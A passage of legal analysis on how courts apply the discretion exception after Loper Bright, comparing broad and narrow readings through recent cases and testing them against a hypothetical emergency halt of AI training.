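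Suppose the Department permits a project that would harass 15 percent of the whales. If "small numbers" has a single meaning that the court must find, the judge has to decide whether 15 percent is small. The text gives no threshold, so the judge would end up weighing harm to the whales against the value of the project. On the broad reading, the best meaning of the sentence is that the Department sets the threshold. The judge then asks whether anyone could reasonably call 15 percent small, and whether the Department gave adequate reasons.

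The broad reading seems more natural here, but the same two words could produce another kind of dispute. If a species has only 400 members left, a project that harasses 100 of them affects a small number of animals but a large share of the population. Under Stephenson's test, a judge would have to choose between these two meanings and decide whether Congress meant the count or the share, even if the Department had studied whales for decades.

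Under the same test, the computing threshold for an AI halt would be like the percentage of whales, but deciding whether "appropriate" measures can include a ban would mean choosing between two meanings.

### How much Loper Bright changed

If flexible terms usually delegate a choice, Loper Bright took less power from agencies than many people first thought. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (2025), calls the decision an "expressive act", meaning that its main purpose was to declare that courts have the final word on law. His evidence is that Roberts did not criticize any particular agency reading that courts had upheld under Chevron, and that the Court left forty years of those holdings in place when it could have reopened them.

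Desai also points out that judges who distrusted agencies could already rule against them under Chevron by finding the statute clear at the first step. Since Loper Bright, a judge who would have accepted an agency's reading at Chevron's second step can often reach the same result by finding that Congress delegated discretion. The judge has to look for vague words rather than ambiguous ones, but Desai notes that one appeals court has already used the exception to uphold an overtime rule that the trial court had upheld under Chevron. Courts also have no more expertise or staff than before. He acknowledges that nobody knows how many of the old second-step cases will fit the exception, and that the decision, combined with others, could weaken agencies over time.

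In *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), the law professor Mila Sohoni observes that none of the statutes Roberts cited in the opinion uses "magic words" to delegate. He also cited them without suggesting they might be unconstitutional, and only Justice Thomas wrote that Chevron deference had violated the Constitution. Sohoni concludes that the opinion could support a good deal of agency power, though she expects that power to be contested. Thomas Merrill, whose article she was answering, thinks the outcome depends on how broadly the Supreme Court defines the category of delegations.

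Predictions of how often courts will strike down agency actions are still imprecise. Sohoni quotes Cass Sunstein's guess that a rise of 3 or 4 percent in that rate would be surprisingly small, and a rise of 30 or 40 percent shockingly large.

Other scholars agree that much of Chevron survives but do not mean it as praise. In *Loper Bright's Disingenuity*, Cary Coglianese and David Froomkin accuse the Court of having "only reproduced the Chevron doctrine using different language". Hickman and Wildermuth say more cautiously in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (2025) that the two paragraphs on discretion arguably echo Chevron. Adrian Vermeule, another Harvard professor, expects courts to keep deferring in a rather large range of cases under a different legal framework. The size of that range depends on whether a delegation can be implied. In *Implied Delegations After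 Loper*, Vermeule reports that his co-author Michael Herz tentatively thinks it may have to be express. If Herz is right, an agency would need more than an imprecise word like "small", and the government would have to persuade the court that "appropriate" is itself an express delegation, as Goodson believes.

### Chevron under another name

The main objection to the broad reading is that it makes Loper Bright pointless, because the Supreme Court would have overruled one of its most cited decisions only to change the vocabulary. Kagan suggested in her dissent that following Gray would preserve Chevron in a substantial part of its domain, and critics of deference can quote her as a warning. In a 2024 electricity case, Judge Neomi Rao, dissenting, accused her colleagues of reverting to a "Chevron-like framework", which they denied.

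Flexible terms are also so common that an agency can often find one. The fisheries statute allows "necessary and appropriate" measures, so the government might have won Loper Bright, the case that ended Chevron, by arguing that making herring boats pay for observers was an appropriate measure.

Sohoni replies that Loper Bright governs how judges decide cases, not who should win them. A judge may independently conclude that Congress gave an agency a wide choice. A judge who rejected that conclusion because Chevron would have led to the same result would be overriding Congress.

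This reply depends on courts taking the limits of the delegated power seriously. Goodson accepts that they must, and says judges should determine a power's limits partly by Congress's purposes in granting it, as the Supreme Court has done even with a phrase as loose as "public interest".

The herring boat owners argued that Congress had listed who must pay for observers and that the list excluded them. Stephenson treats whether a statutory list is complete as a question with two possible answers, so a judge would decide it without deferring to the agency. If the owners were right, the word "appropriate" could not justify the rule making them pay.

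A company could make the same argument against an AI halt if the emergency statute listed the measures the President may take and did not include stopping production. Without such a list, the judge would have to rely mainly on the statute's purpose, and the government could argue that almost any measure against dangerous AI serves the national defense.

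## The narrow readings: the statute must say whose judgment counts, or grant a specific power

A judge who thinks the broad reading gives agencies too much power can require more than a flexible term before finding a delegation. Some judges and lawyers require a clause saying whose judgment counts, such as "if the Administrator finds". The law professors Kristin Hickman and Amy Wildermuth instead ask whether Congress gave the agency authority over a particular subject or only general authority to make rules. An emergency halt to AI training could fail either test even if it would survive the broad reading.

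### The hardship case

The leading opinion for the judgment-clause view is *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), an immigration case from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Moctezuma-Reyes entered the country illegally from Mexico in 2005, and the Department of Homeland Security began proceedings to remove him in 2018. The Attorney General may cancel a removal only if the person meets four conditions, one of which is that removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a spouse, parent or child who is a citizen or permanent resident. Two of Moctezuma-Reyes's sons, aged 14 and 7, were American citizens, and he and his adult daughter supported the household on about $50,000 a year. An immigration judge found that the sons' hardship would not meet the standard, and the Board of Immigration Appeals agreed.

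Judge Thapar, writing for two of the three judges, had to decide who gives that phrase its legal meaning. He conceded that it looks a bit like "appropriate" or "reasonable", but held that broad language never delegates by itself. Congress must also use a word such as "judgment", "opinion" or "finds" to empower the agency to judge whether the standard is met. Both statutes in footnote 6 of Loper Bright have such a clause. Thapar wrote that Loper Bright, which overruled Chevron, "didn't quietly reinstitute it", and reasoned that if broad language were enough, courts would again be treating imprecise words as implied delegations.

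The rest of his argument came from the immigration statute. The Board has discretion over the last step, because the Attorney General "may" cancel the removal of an eligible person, but the text does not leave eligibility to the Board's opinion. Elsewhere in the statute, Congress did use such language, letting the Secretary of Homeland Security grant permanent residence to certain people who, in the Secretary's "opinion", would suffer extreme hardship if removed. An older version of the hardship provision had also depended on "the opinion of the Attorney General", but Congress removed those words. Earlier in 2024, the Supreme Court had rejected the government's attempt to read the provision as if they were still there.

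So the court interpreted the phrase itself. Thapar concluded that the hardship must be significantly different from, or greater than, what a deported person's family normally experiences, which nearly matched the test the Board had used since 2001. The court owed the Board some deference on whether the family's circumstances met that standard, because this was a mixed question of law and fact, but Thapar saw no need to say how much. The court ruled against Moctezuma-Reyes because money trouble and grief usually follow a removal, the daughter would still be working, and neither boy had compelling special needs at school.

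Judge Stranch agreed only with the result. She objected that neither side had raised or briefed the question of the Board's discretion, although the answer would affect scores of other removal cases. She also read Loper Bright as a reason for caution, because the Supreme Court and her own court had long enforced the Board's test. Thapar replied that the parties were disputing what the statute meant, that the government had asked for deference, and that judges have a duty to say what the law is.

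Stranch's objection somewhat reduces the opinion's weight. No lawyer had argued for or against the judgment-clause rule, and because the court and the Board read the statute in nearly the same way, the government would have won with or without deference. The opinion is still a published precedent, and lawyers have treated it as important. Law360's *6th Circ. Ruling Paves Path Out Of Loper Bright 'Twilight Zone'* describes it as essentially creating a clear-statement rule, under which a court defers only if a statute has both a broad term and words that confer judgment.

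### What the clause has to cover

The judgment-clause view supplies the test that Roberts left out. Judges would seldom disagree about whether a statute contains the words "as he deems". Congress can also write such clauses when it wants to, as the immigration statute shows.

But the clause must attach to the right decision. The Board's discretion over whether to cancel a removal did not extend to deciding who was eligible, and an emergency statute could similarly grant discretion over one decision but not another. Suppose Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce take "necessary measures" whenever "the Secretary finds" a threat to the country's computer networks. The clause covers whether a threat exists but not whether a nationwide training ban is necessary to meet it, so on Thapar's reasoning a judge would decide the second question independently. If Congress had written "measures the Secretary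 finds necessary", the clause would cover the choice of measure too.

Even then, the judge would fix the limits of the power, and a company could argue that "measures" never included a training ban.

### The Foundation's argument

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation is an advocate in this debate. Its senior policy counsel, Ryan Mulvey, has been lead counsel in the Loper Bright litigation from the start, through another group, the Cause of Action Institute. In the foundation's post answering Stephenson's article, Mulvey wrote that Thapar had made a compelling case. Mulvey thinks courts should defer only where Congress has expressly given an agency discretion or explicitly limited judicial review. He argues that if judges could still find implied delegations, they could avoid hard questions of interpretation as they did under Chevron.

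He also doubts that the Gray doctrine, which Stephenson wants to revive, ever existed as a coherent rule. The newsboys and coal-railroad decisions may be anomalies, or they may have involved a kind of express delegation, because Congress had told those agencies to apply broad terms to particular cases.

Mulvey is less strict than Thapar, however, about the words that matter most for an AI halt. Later in the same post, he treats "reasonable" and "appropriate" as express delegations on their own, because the best meaning of such a word lets the agency choose among lawful options. This is hard to reconcile with Thapar's rule that broad language is never enough, and it is close to what Goodson, who reads the exception broadly, says about the same words.

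Mulvey's discussion of *Seven County*, a 2025 Supreme Court case about environmental reviews, suggests how he might reconcile the two positions. Federal law requires an agency to prepare a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts decide what "detailed" means, but that the agency mostly decides which details a particular report needs, and courts owe that choice "substantial deference". The statute attaches no judgment clause to the word, and Stephenson has questioned whether Thapar's rule is consistent with the decision. Mulvey answers that the statute "authorizes and directs" agencies to prepare these reports, which is enough to call for their expert judgment. If he is right, an express instruction to act can delegate discretion without a judgment clause, and far more statutes will qualify than Thapar's opinion suggests.

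Mulvey and Pepson, a colleague at the Foundation, apply the same distinction to the herring boats' observer rule in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026). They want courts to decide without deference whether charging owners for observers can count as a "necessary and appropriate" measure at all. They separate this from the question of whether the Fisheries Service had adequate reasons for putting the charge in the herring plan. They complain that courts and government lawyers tend to treat the two questions as one. Like Sohoni, they deny that respecting a delegation brings Chevron back.

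In a lawsuit over an AI halt, their approach, like Stephenson's, would let the judge decide whether "appropriate" measures can include a training ban. On this point, the arguments of the Foundation's lawyers and of one of their main academic opponents would probably both help the company.

### The broad side's reply to Thapar

Supporters of the broad reading can answer Thapar from the text of Loper Bright. Thapar wrote that an agency may apply a broad standard "only when" the statute also mentions the agency's finding or judgment, but Roberts imposed no such condition. Roberts used the word "expressly" only for statutes that tell an agency to define a term, not for statutes that let an agency fill up details or regulate under a flexible term.

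The immigration statute was also unusually bad for the government because Congress had deleted a judgment clause from it. A judge who reads the exception broadly could treat the deletion as proof that Congress had withdrawn the discretion. That would explain the result without any rule about statutes that never had such a clause.

Thapar's rule also raises a practical problem. One federal law provides for regulations that impose "reasonable" painting, branding or other marking requirements on unprocessed timber. Unless the law also says whose judgment counts, under his rule a judge would decide whether a requirement to paint logs is reasonable. Congress presumably expected the agency writing the regulations to decide that.

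The broad reading better fits what Roberts wrote. But Thapar's rule is easier to apply, and it would do more to stop courts from reviving Chevron under another name, which may appeal to judges who disliked Chevron.

### Powers with a subject and powers without one

Under Chevron, courts focused on the disputed word, such as "stationary source". Hickman and Wildermuth think Loper Bright requires courts to look instead at the provision that gives the agency its power to act. They sort these provisions by whether Congress named a subject.

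In a *specific* grant, Congress chooses the subject of the rules. The Endangered Species Act, for example, requires the Secretary to determine which species are endangered or threatened, lists five possible causes and requires the best available data. A specific grant can be worded much more loosely. When related corporations file a single tax return, the Treasury may write whatever rules it needs to reflect their tax liability clearly, and these may differ from the rules for corporations that file separately. That is still a specific grant, because Congress chose the subject. A committee of the New York State Bar Association counted 550 specific grants in the tax code.

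Many regulatory statutes also contain a *general* grant, sometimes called a housekeeping provision, usually in the administrative part of the statute. The Treasury may issue "all needful rules and regulations for the enforcement of" the tax code, and the EPA may issue regulations "necessary to carry out" its functions under the Clean Water Act. Each provision covers the whole statute. An agency can use such a grant to deal with problems Congress did not foresee, such as a conflict between two sections.

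Some provisions are *hybrids*, worded like general grants but placed in a section on a specific subject. For example, a section of the tax code on buying a company's stock requires the Treasury to write rules "necessary or appropriate to carry out the purposes of this section".

Hickman and Wildermuth would apply the discretion exception, with its arbitrary-and-capricious review, to specific grants and hybrids. Under a general grant, the court would decide for itself what the statute requires, though it might give some weight to the agency's view. The agency could still issue binding rules, but only ones a court could have derived from the statute by ordinary interpretation. For example, it could decide which of two conflicting sections prevails, subject to the court's correction, but it could not create a new obligation.

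Hickman and Wildermuth's best evidence is that every statute Roberts cited in footnotes 5 and 6 contains a specific grant or, at the loosest, a hybrid. They also point out that before the New Deal, the Supreme Court gave the force of law to rules made under specific grants but not to rules made under general ones. Courts later stopped making this distinction, and in 2011 the Supreme Court expressly refused to make it when applying Chevron to tax regulations. Hickman and Wildermuth think Loper Bright offers a chance to bring it back.

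Hickman and Wildermuth admit that Roberts never mentioned general grants as a category, and that Congress has not followed these drafting conventions carefully. A Congress that legislated after Chevron was decided in 1984 may even have expected courts to defer to rules made under a general grant. That last problem is smaller for the DPA and IEEPA, the emergency statutes most relevant to AI. Congress passed both during the period when Hickman and Wildermuth say the conventions existed, which ran from before the APA until at least the start of the Chevron era.

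Their scheme covers only rules, and they leave agency decisions in individual cases for later work. It might therefore not cover a pause in training one company's model.

### A nurse's overtime

The broad side can reply that Roberts described general grants without naming them. A power to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme sounds very much like a power to make the rules needed to carry out a statute. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group that has long challenged regulations, took this view in Joseffer and Walker's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2025). It argued that an agency with general rulemaking authority can sometimes fill up details, and can regulate within the limits of a flexible term found elsewhere in the statute.

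The Chamber filed its brief in *Lesko v. United States*, which the Federal Circuit decided in December 2025. Jillian Lesko, a nurse for the Indian Health Service during the pandemic, alleged that supervisors regularly made nurses stay late without pay. A 1945 statute entitles federal employees to pay for overtime that is "officially ordered or approved". Four days after Congress enacted it, the government's personnel agency issued a rule that only a written order or approval counts. Lesko had not alleged that she had one. The agency's successor, the Office of Personnel Management, relied on a provision that lets it issue regulations "necessary for the administration of this subchapter".

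Lesko lost seven to four. Chief Judge Moore refused to defer to the agency's reading of "officially ordered or approved", and rejected the government's claim that the phrase itself required writing. But she thought "officially" implied some formal process, which Congress had not spelled out. She held that the rulemaking provision let the agency fill in that detail. She also held that the provision was flexible because it uses the word "necessary", as does the power-plant provision in footnote 6. But the overtime provision, unlike the power-plant one, has no judgment clause.

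Moore then examined whether the writing requirement was necessary. The agency could not run an overtime system without deciding how managers authorize overtime, and Lesko's lawyers had conceded that it could at least decide which managers may do so. Moore saw no reason to let the agency decide who gives approval but not what form it takes.

The Chamber, despite its view of general grants, had told the court that "officially ordered or approved" called for ordinary interpretation and delegated no discretion. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Applying Loper Bright, Federal Circuit Upholds OPM Overtime Rule* warned of the danger of relying on catch-all provisions. In August 2026 Lesko's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to reverse. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Morrison, Korovilas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same subchapter specifically lets the agency determine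 who counts as a "law enforcement officer", while no provision gives it that power over "officially ordered or approved". The petition cites Thapar's opinion as well as Hickman and Wildermuth. It argues that if each of the many general grants in the federal code lets an agency define statutory terms, Loper Bright will have changed very little.

Lesko seriously weakens both narrow readings, but it would help Commerce only to a limited extent in defending an AI halt. The written-approval rule in that case completed a process that Congress had already required. To use a general grant in the same way, Commerce would have to find another provision of the emergency statute that already called for restrictions on production and left their form open.

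### Four phrases compared

If Commerce orders a halt under an emergency law and a company disputes the measure Commerce chose, the outcome could depend on which of four common phrases Congress used in the law.

| Words in the law | Broad reading | Judgment-clause view | Hickman and Wildermuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appropriate" | Commerce chooses | The judge decides | Commerce chooses if the provision has its own subject |
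| "necessary" | Uncertain, because the judge must first decide how strict the word is | The judge decides | Commerce chooses if the provision has its own subject |
| "as he deems necessary or appropriate" | Commerce chooses | Commerce chooses | Commerce chooses if the provision has its own subject |
| "such rules as may be necessary to carry out this Act" | Disputed, though Commerce may be able to fill in details of other provisions | The judge decides | The judge decides |

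Wherever Commerce chooses, the judge still fixes the limits of its power.

The two narrow views can give opposite answers about the same law. If a section on protecting computer networks let Commerce issue rules requiring "appropriate" safeguards, Hickman and Wildermuth would find a specific grant, but Thapar would find no clause specifying whose judgment counts. If the law instead ended with a power to make "such rules as the Secretary deems necessary to carry out this Act", Thapar would find that clause, but Hickman and Wildermuth would find only a general grant, because the wording does not name a specific subject for the rules.

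"Necessary" is the hardest of these words for the broad reading, but Hickman and Wildermuth list it beside "reasonable", "feasible" and "appropriate" as a term that widens an agency's discretion when Congress has named the subject.

The last phrase fails Thapar's test because "may be necessary" leaves open who judges the necessity. Replacing "this Act" with "this section" would make no difference to him, but Hickman and Wildermuth might then treat a general grant as a hybrid. They would still treat it as general if the agency relied on the hybrid's loose wording without tying its action to the rest of the section. So if Commerce based an order on a section about computer networks, it would have to explain how stopping a training run protects those networks.

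## How courts have applied the exception since 2024

By the middle of 2025, judges had decided enough cases under Loper Bright for researchers to start counting them. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. They wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental and other regulation, and they offer their results partly as advice to lawyers. They counted a case as an agency win if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for some other reason. Their figures can be sorted by the point that settled each case:

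| What settled the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier court had fixed the meaning under Chevron | 5 | 5 |
| The judge found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The judge found that the statute delegates discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The judge chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 |

Agencies won 57 percent of the time overall, compared with 77 percent under Chevron in a 2017 study. Courts found a delegation in about a fifth of the cases, and agencies nearly always won those. In the other 73 cases, agencies won about half the time.

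Those 16 wins do not mean that an agency can expect to win nine times in ten by invoking the exception. A judge who finds a delegation has usually already rejected the challenger's main argument, leaving only the agency's reasoning to attack. Goodwin and Holm do not count the cases in which an agency asked for that finding and failed to get it, though they list some terms that courts might have treated as delegations but did not, such as "offense" and "crime of child abuse". The sample is also so small that two more losses would have lowered the win rate to roughly what it was under Chevron.

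Agencies did worst when a judge called the statute unambiguous. This may only mean that judges call a statute unambiguous when they think the agency's reading is plainly wrong, since ambiguity no longer earns an agency deference. Agencies also gained little from their own experience. In 15 of the 49 cases in which the judge chose the best reading, the judge also considered whether to give the agency's view some weight, for instance because the agency had held it consistently. The agency won 8 of those 15.

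The study does not divide the 18 delegation cases by statutory wording, so it does not show whether the judges relied on a flexible term, a judgment clause or an express instruction to define a word. Individual decisions are more helpful on that point.

### A power to "define and delimit"

Federal law entitles most workers to overtime pay but exempts those who work in an executive, administrative or professional capacity. It authorizes the Secretary of Labor to "define and delimit" those terms. For decades the Labor Department has required, among other things, that an exempt employee earn a minimum salary, and in 2019 it raised the minimum from $455 to $684 a week. Robert Mayfield, who runs fast-food restaurants in Texas, sued, arguing that the exemption depends on what employees do, not on what they earn.

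The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court that often rules against federal agencies, upheld the rule in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), less than three months after Loper Bright. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod treated "define and delimit" as an explicit delegation and concluded that it covered a salary test, because a person's pay is some evidence of whether that person is really an executive. But she said the Secretary would exceed that delegation, replacing the statute's words instead of defining them, if the minimum salary often classified employees differently than their actual jobs would.

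Two months later, a federal trial judge in Texas used that limit to strike down a newer rule, which would have raised the minimum to $1,128 a week in January 2025. He reasoned that at that level, pay would outweigh duties for too many employees. The courts thus held that the same delegation allowed a lower salary minimum but not this higher one, which the Department had set using a new method.

The ruling against the newer rule could make the computing threshold in an AI halt harder to defend. The threshold had earlier seemed safely within the agency's discretion, like the share of a whale population that counts as a "small number". But if the statute allowed a halt only for dangerous training, and Commerce set the threshold so low that it mostly caught harmless projects, a company could argue that Commerce had replaced the danger test with a size test.

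### An express delegation that was not enough

The Supreme Court went further in limiting an express delegation in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026). Daniel Rutherford committed two armed robberies in 2003 and received a sentence of more than 42 years. At least 32 of those years came from a law that added a 25-year term for a second gun count. Congress softened that law in 2018, but not for people already sentenced. Under the new version, Rutherford's minimum for the gun counts would have been 14 years.

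Another provision lets a judge shorten a prison term for "extraordinary and compelling reasons". Congress told the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing policy, to describe those reasons, and expressly ruled out only rehabilitation on its own. In 2023 the Commission added "unusually long" sentences to its list. To qualify, a prisoner had to have served at least ten years, and there had to be a gross disparity between the old sentence and the one the new law would produce.

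The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Commission could not do this. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority, the same six justices who had overruled Chevron. Citing the discretion exception, she accepted that Congress had empowered the Commission to give meaning to the phrase, and that "extraordinary" and "compelling" leave room for judgment. But the Commission's view had to stay within "the statutory goalposts, no matter how wide they might be". She reasoned that Congress usually changes penalties only for future cases, so the gap in Rutherford's case was ordinary. She also could not see how Congress's deliberate choice to leave old sentences alone could be a compelling reason to shorten one.

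Barrett declined to say where the goalposts stood. She needed to decide only that this one reason lay outside them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the Court should have asked only whether the Commission had acted unreasonably, because the sentencing statute contained all three kinds of delegation that Roberts had described. She relied on Batterton, the 1977 welfare case in which the Court left a definition to the agency. Michael Pepson, Mulvey's colleague, defended the majority in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court's Opinion in Rutherford* (2026). He argued that judges must first determine the outer limits of the agency's power for themselves, and that the dissent's use of Batterton is hard to reconcile with Roberts's rule that a statute has one best meaning.

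Rutherford would help a company challenge an AI halt even if the emergency statute contained a clear delegation. The company could ask the judge to hold that the delegation does not cover a training ban, without having to define the full extent of the President's power. But Barrett had an unusually good reason for limiting the Commission's discretion, because its policy would have softened the effect of a specific decision by Congress. A company would have a much stronger case if it could find a comparable decision about industrial production or computing.

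### The herring boats return

The boat owners whose cases ended Chevron deference still have no final answer on whether they must pay for observers. The Supreme Court sent both cases back, and in 2025 Judge William Smith in Rhode Island again ruled for the government in the one brought by the fishing company Relentless.

Smith gave two reasons. The first, which had little to do with the exception, was that Congress let the National Marine Fisheries Service require observers on board, and the government does not normally reimburse businesses for the cost of obeying its rules. The second was the provision that lets a fishery plan include other measures that "are determined to be necessary and appropriate" for conserving and managing the fishery. Smith found that this provision delegates "a large degree of discretionary authority" and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen’s Case That Overturned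 Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld*, ruled that making the industry pay for observers falls within that authority.

Critics objected to how little Smith wrote about the limits of that authority. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rhode Island Judge Rules Against Fishermen in Companion Case to Loper Bright* criticizes him for going straight from finding discretion to repeating his earlier view that the Service had reasoned adequately. The Foundation has a stake in the dispute, since Mulvey represents the owners in the Loper Bright case. But the complaint is serious, because the owners' best argument, that Congress listed who must pay and left them out, is about the limits of the Service's authority.

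Relentless and its allies took the case to the First Circuit, the regional appeals court. In a brief filed in January, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) argued that the power to place monitors on a boat does not include the power to make the crew's employer pay the monitors' salaries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Loper Bright case itself went back to the appeals court in Washington, which had put it on hold by January (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce*, 2026).

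The government then changed its mind about the policy. *NOAA Fisheries wants to ditch Atlantic herring monitors* (Yachnin, 2026) reported that the head of the Service wrote to the New England fishery council on May 1, 2026, pressing it to reverse its decision on monitoring. *Update from Loper Bright* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026) adds that the letter raised the possibility that the Secretary of Commerce would rescind the requirement directly if the council did nothing. The letter cited an executive order on the competitiveness of American seafood and did not mention the end of Chevron.

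This reversal could leave the legal question unanswered, because the First Circuit might dismiss the appeal once the owners no longer had to pay. If Smith was right that the choice belongs to the agency, the reversal would not protect the owners for long, because a later administration could bring the charge back with new reasons. Only a ruling that the statute never allowed the charge would prevent that. Anthropic was in a similar position after Commerce withdrew its June export controls.

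### How necessary is "necessary"?

Lesko, a case about a nurse's overtime, is the clearest test so far of whether a broad rulemaking power delegates discretion. The Federal Circuit had upheld the rule requiring written approval for overtime in 2004, under Chevron. In 2025 it refused to defer to the agency, but it found that the statute delegated discretion and upheld the rule again. This strongly supports the suspicion that the exception is Chevron under another name, though the judges did have to identify a provision that delegates the power, a step that a court applying Chevron could skip.

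The argument over "necessary", the key word in the Office of Personnel Management's rulemaking power, is the most useful part of the decision for an AI case. Lesko argued that a writing requirement could not be necessary, because the government had been able to pay its workers without one. From 1956 to 2004, the courts had allowed employees to claim overtime that their supervisors had induced them to work without a written order.

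Chief Judge Moore accepted practical advantages as enough to make the requirement "necessary". Written approval limits unexpected bills, helps agencies track overtime, provides evidence that a manager wanted the work done, and lets employees know they will be paid. The old rule about induced overtime had also led to a long run of inconsistent decisions. Moore did not define "necessary", but she can't have meant indispensable, because the government had managed without the requirement for 48 years.

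If other courts read "necessary" this loosely, much of the difference between it and "appropriate" would disappear. The government could then defend a nationwide AI halt without proving that a narrower pause would fail. But Moore stressed that Lesko had not seriously disputed the government's practical reasons. A company with an expensive training run at stake would dispute every reason given for a halt, and judges may demand more justification for stopping a business than for requiring a signature.

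Judge Kara Stoll dissented for four judges. She thought the best meaning of "officially ordered or approved" included spoken orders, because Congress had required approval "in writing" in another subsection of the statute but not in this one. She also relied on a 2015 decision about nurses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Their overtime statute uses the same phrase, and the Federal Circuit had read it to cover overtime without written approval, but the department had no regulation requiring written approval.

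She objected to the delegation itself because of the distance between the two provisions. In the water pollution statute that Roberts cited, the official's judgment and the limits the official must set appear in the same sentence. The provision granting power to administer the pay rules is in a separate section and does not mention overtime approval. Other parts of the overtime section specify what the Office must decide, such as when a firefighter who swaps shifts counts as having worked. Stoll inferred that Congress knew how to delegate a particular question and had not delegated this one.

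Moore found it reassuring that such powers are common, and she listed similar ones held by the Department of Veterans Affairs, the EPA, the Treasury and two regulatory commissions. Hickman and Wildermuth, the scholars who would deny the exception to general grants, would see the list as the problem, because it suggests that nearly every agency has a provision of this kind to rely on. Lesko's petition to the Supreme Court makes a similar argument.

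### A railway in Utah

In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court gave agencies their most helpful statement on discretion since *Loper Bright*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board approved the railway after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court in Washington set the approval aside, partly because it found that the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the effects of refining the oil elsewhere.

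All eight justices who took part sided with the Board. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that judges decide afresh what a statute means, as Loper Bright requires, but normally apply arbitrary-and-capricious review when an agency uses discretion that a statute grants. Decisions about how much detail a report needs, which effects to study and how far to follow them are mostly discretionary, and courts should accept them if they are reasonable. Kavanaugh also interpreted the statute himself, holding that it did not require the Board to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects.

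Government lawyers would rely on this opinion to defend the factual side of an AI halt, since predicting what an unfinished model might do is at least as speculative as predicting how many wells a railway will bring. But the environmental statute only requires agencies to study a project before deciding on it, and does not dictate the decision. The Court was also protecting construction from delay. Kavanaugh complained that lawsuits over these reports had slowed projects and raised their cost, and a judge unsympathetic to a halt could quote that complaint against the government.

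The opinion also fits poorly with Judge Thapar's rule in the hardship case, since the environmental statute has no judgment clause.

### Gorsuch and the "pretty big hole"

On October 13, 2026, the Supreme Court heard another case involving the Sentencing Commission, this time over the commentary it publishes to explain its guidelines. The defendant, Kendrick Beaird, pleaded guilty to having a gun as a convicted felon. The guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a gun that can take a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one holding more than 15 rounds. Beaird's magazine held 17. He argued that this is a normal size today and that the trial judge should not have deferred to the commentary.

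In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such commentary is generally authoritative. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how far that rule survives. Some still follow the commentary unless it conflicts with the guideline, while others consult it only when the guideline is genuinely ambiguous, according to Baker Donelson's *Supreme Court to Reconsider Deference to Sentencing Guidelines Commentary*. The Justice Department sided with Beaird on this question, so the Court appointed a private lawyer to defend the 1993 rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (2026).

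At the argument, Justice Gorsuch warned that deferring to the Commission would leave "a pretty big hole" in Loper Bright. Congress requires judges to consider the Commission's guidelines. If that duty made the Commission's explanations binding, Gorsuch expected other agencies to find similar language in their own statutes and ask for the same treatment. *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), published by Balls & Strikes, a commentary site linked to a progressive campaign group, portrays him as largely alone. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* also described the Court as skeptical of ending deference, and reported that some justices worried about thousands of prisoners asking for new sentences.

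Two of the replies to Gorsuch would have quite different consequences for other agencies. Chief Justice Roberts doubted that Loper Bright was relevant because, he said, it dealt with executive agencies interpreting statutes, whereas the Commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives non-binding advice. A decision on that ground would barely help the Commerce Department. Justice Alito asked how a judge could decide what counts as a large magazine without some deference to "what is essentially a policy call". If the Court adopted Alito's reasoning, government lawyers could apply it to any number that a statute leaves open, including a computing threshold for AI training.

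The Supreme Court's docket showed no decision in *Beaird v. United States* (2025) as of December 2, 2026. The law firm Baker Donelson expects one by June 2027.

### What ordinary readers make of a delegation

All of these judges relied on their own sense of what the words mean. The law professors Marko Petrovic, Kevin Tobia and Daniel Walters have tried to measure how other people understand those words. Because several justices say they read statutes as an ordinary reader would, the professors expect the Court to ask whether a reasonably informed reader, seeing the wording in context, would take it to give an agency some discretion.

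They tested all three kinds of wording on Roberts's list in a series of studies with more than 5,000 Americans who were not lawyers, according to their abstract on Legal Theory Blog. The abstract includes no percentages. In it, they say only that the results bear on how much Loper Bright changed the law and could serve as baselines for lower courts.

Surveys of this kind could considerably strengthen one reading of the exception. If most people think an agency told to take "appropriate" steps may choose among them, a judge who insists on a judgment clause will have trouble claiming that ordinary meaning supports that requirement. If most people see a choice only where Congress spells it out, the broad reading would lose some of its appeal. But Congress writes most regulatory statutes for officials and lawyers, and Hickman and Wildermuth's argument rests on drafting conventions that few members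 of the public have heard of. A survey about whether a word leaves a choice would also be little help in determining how large that choice is, the issue that decided Rutherford.

### Where the courts still disagree

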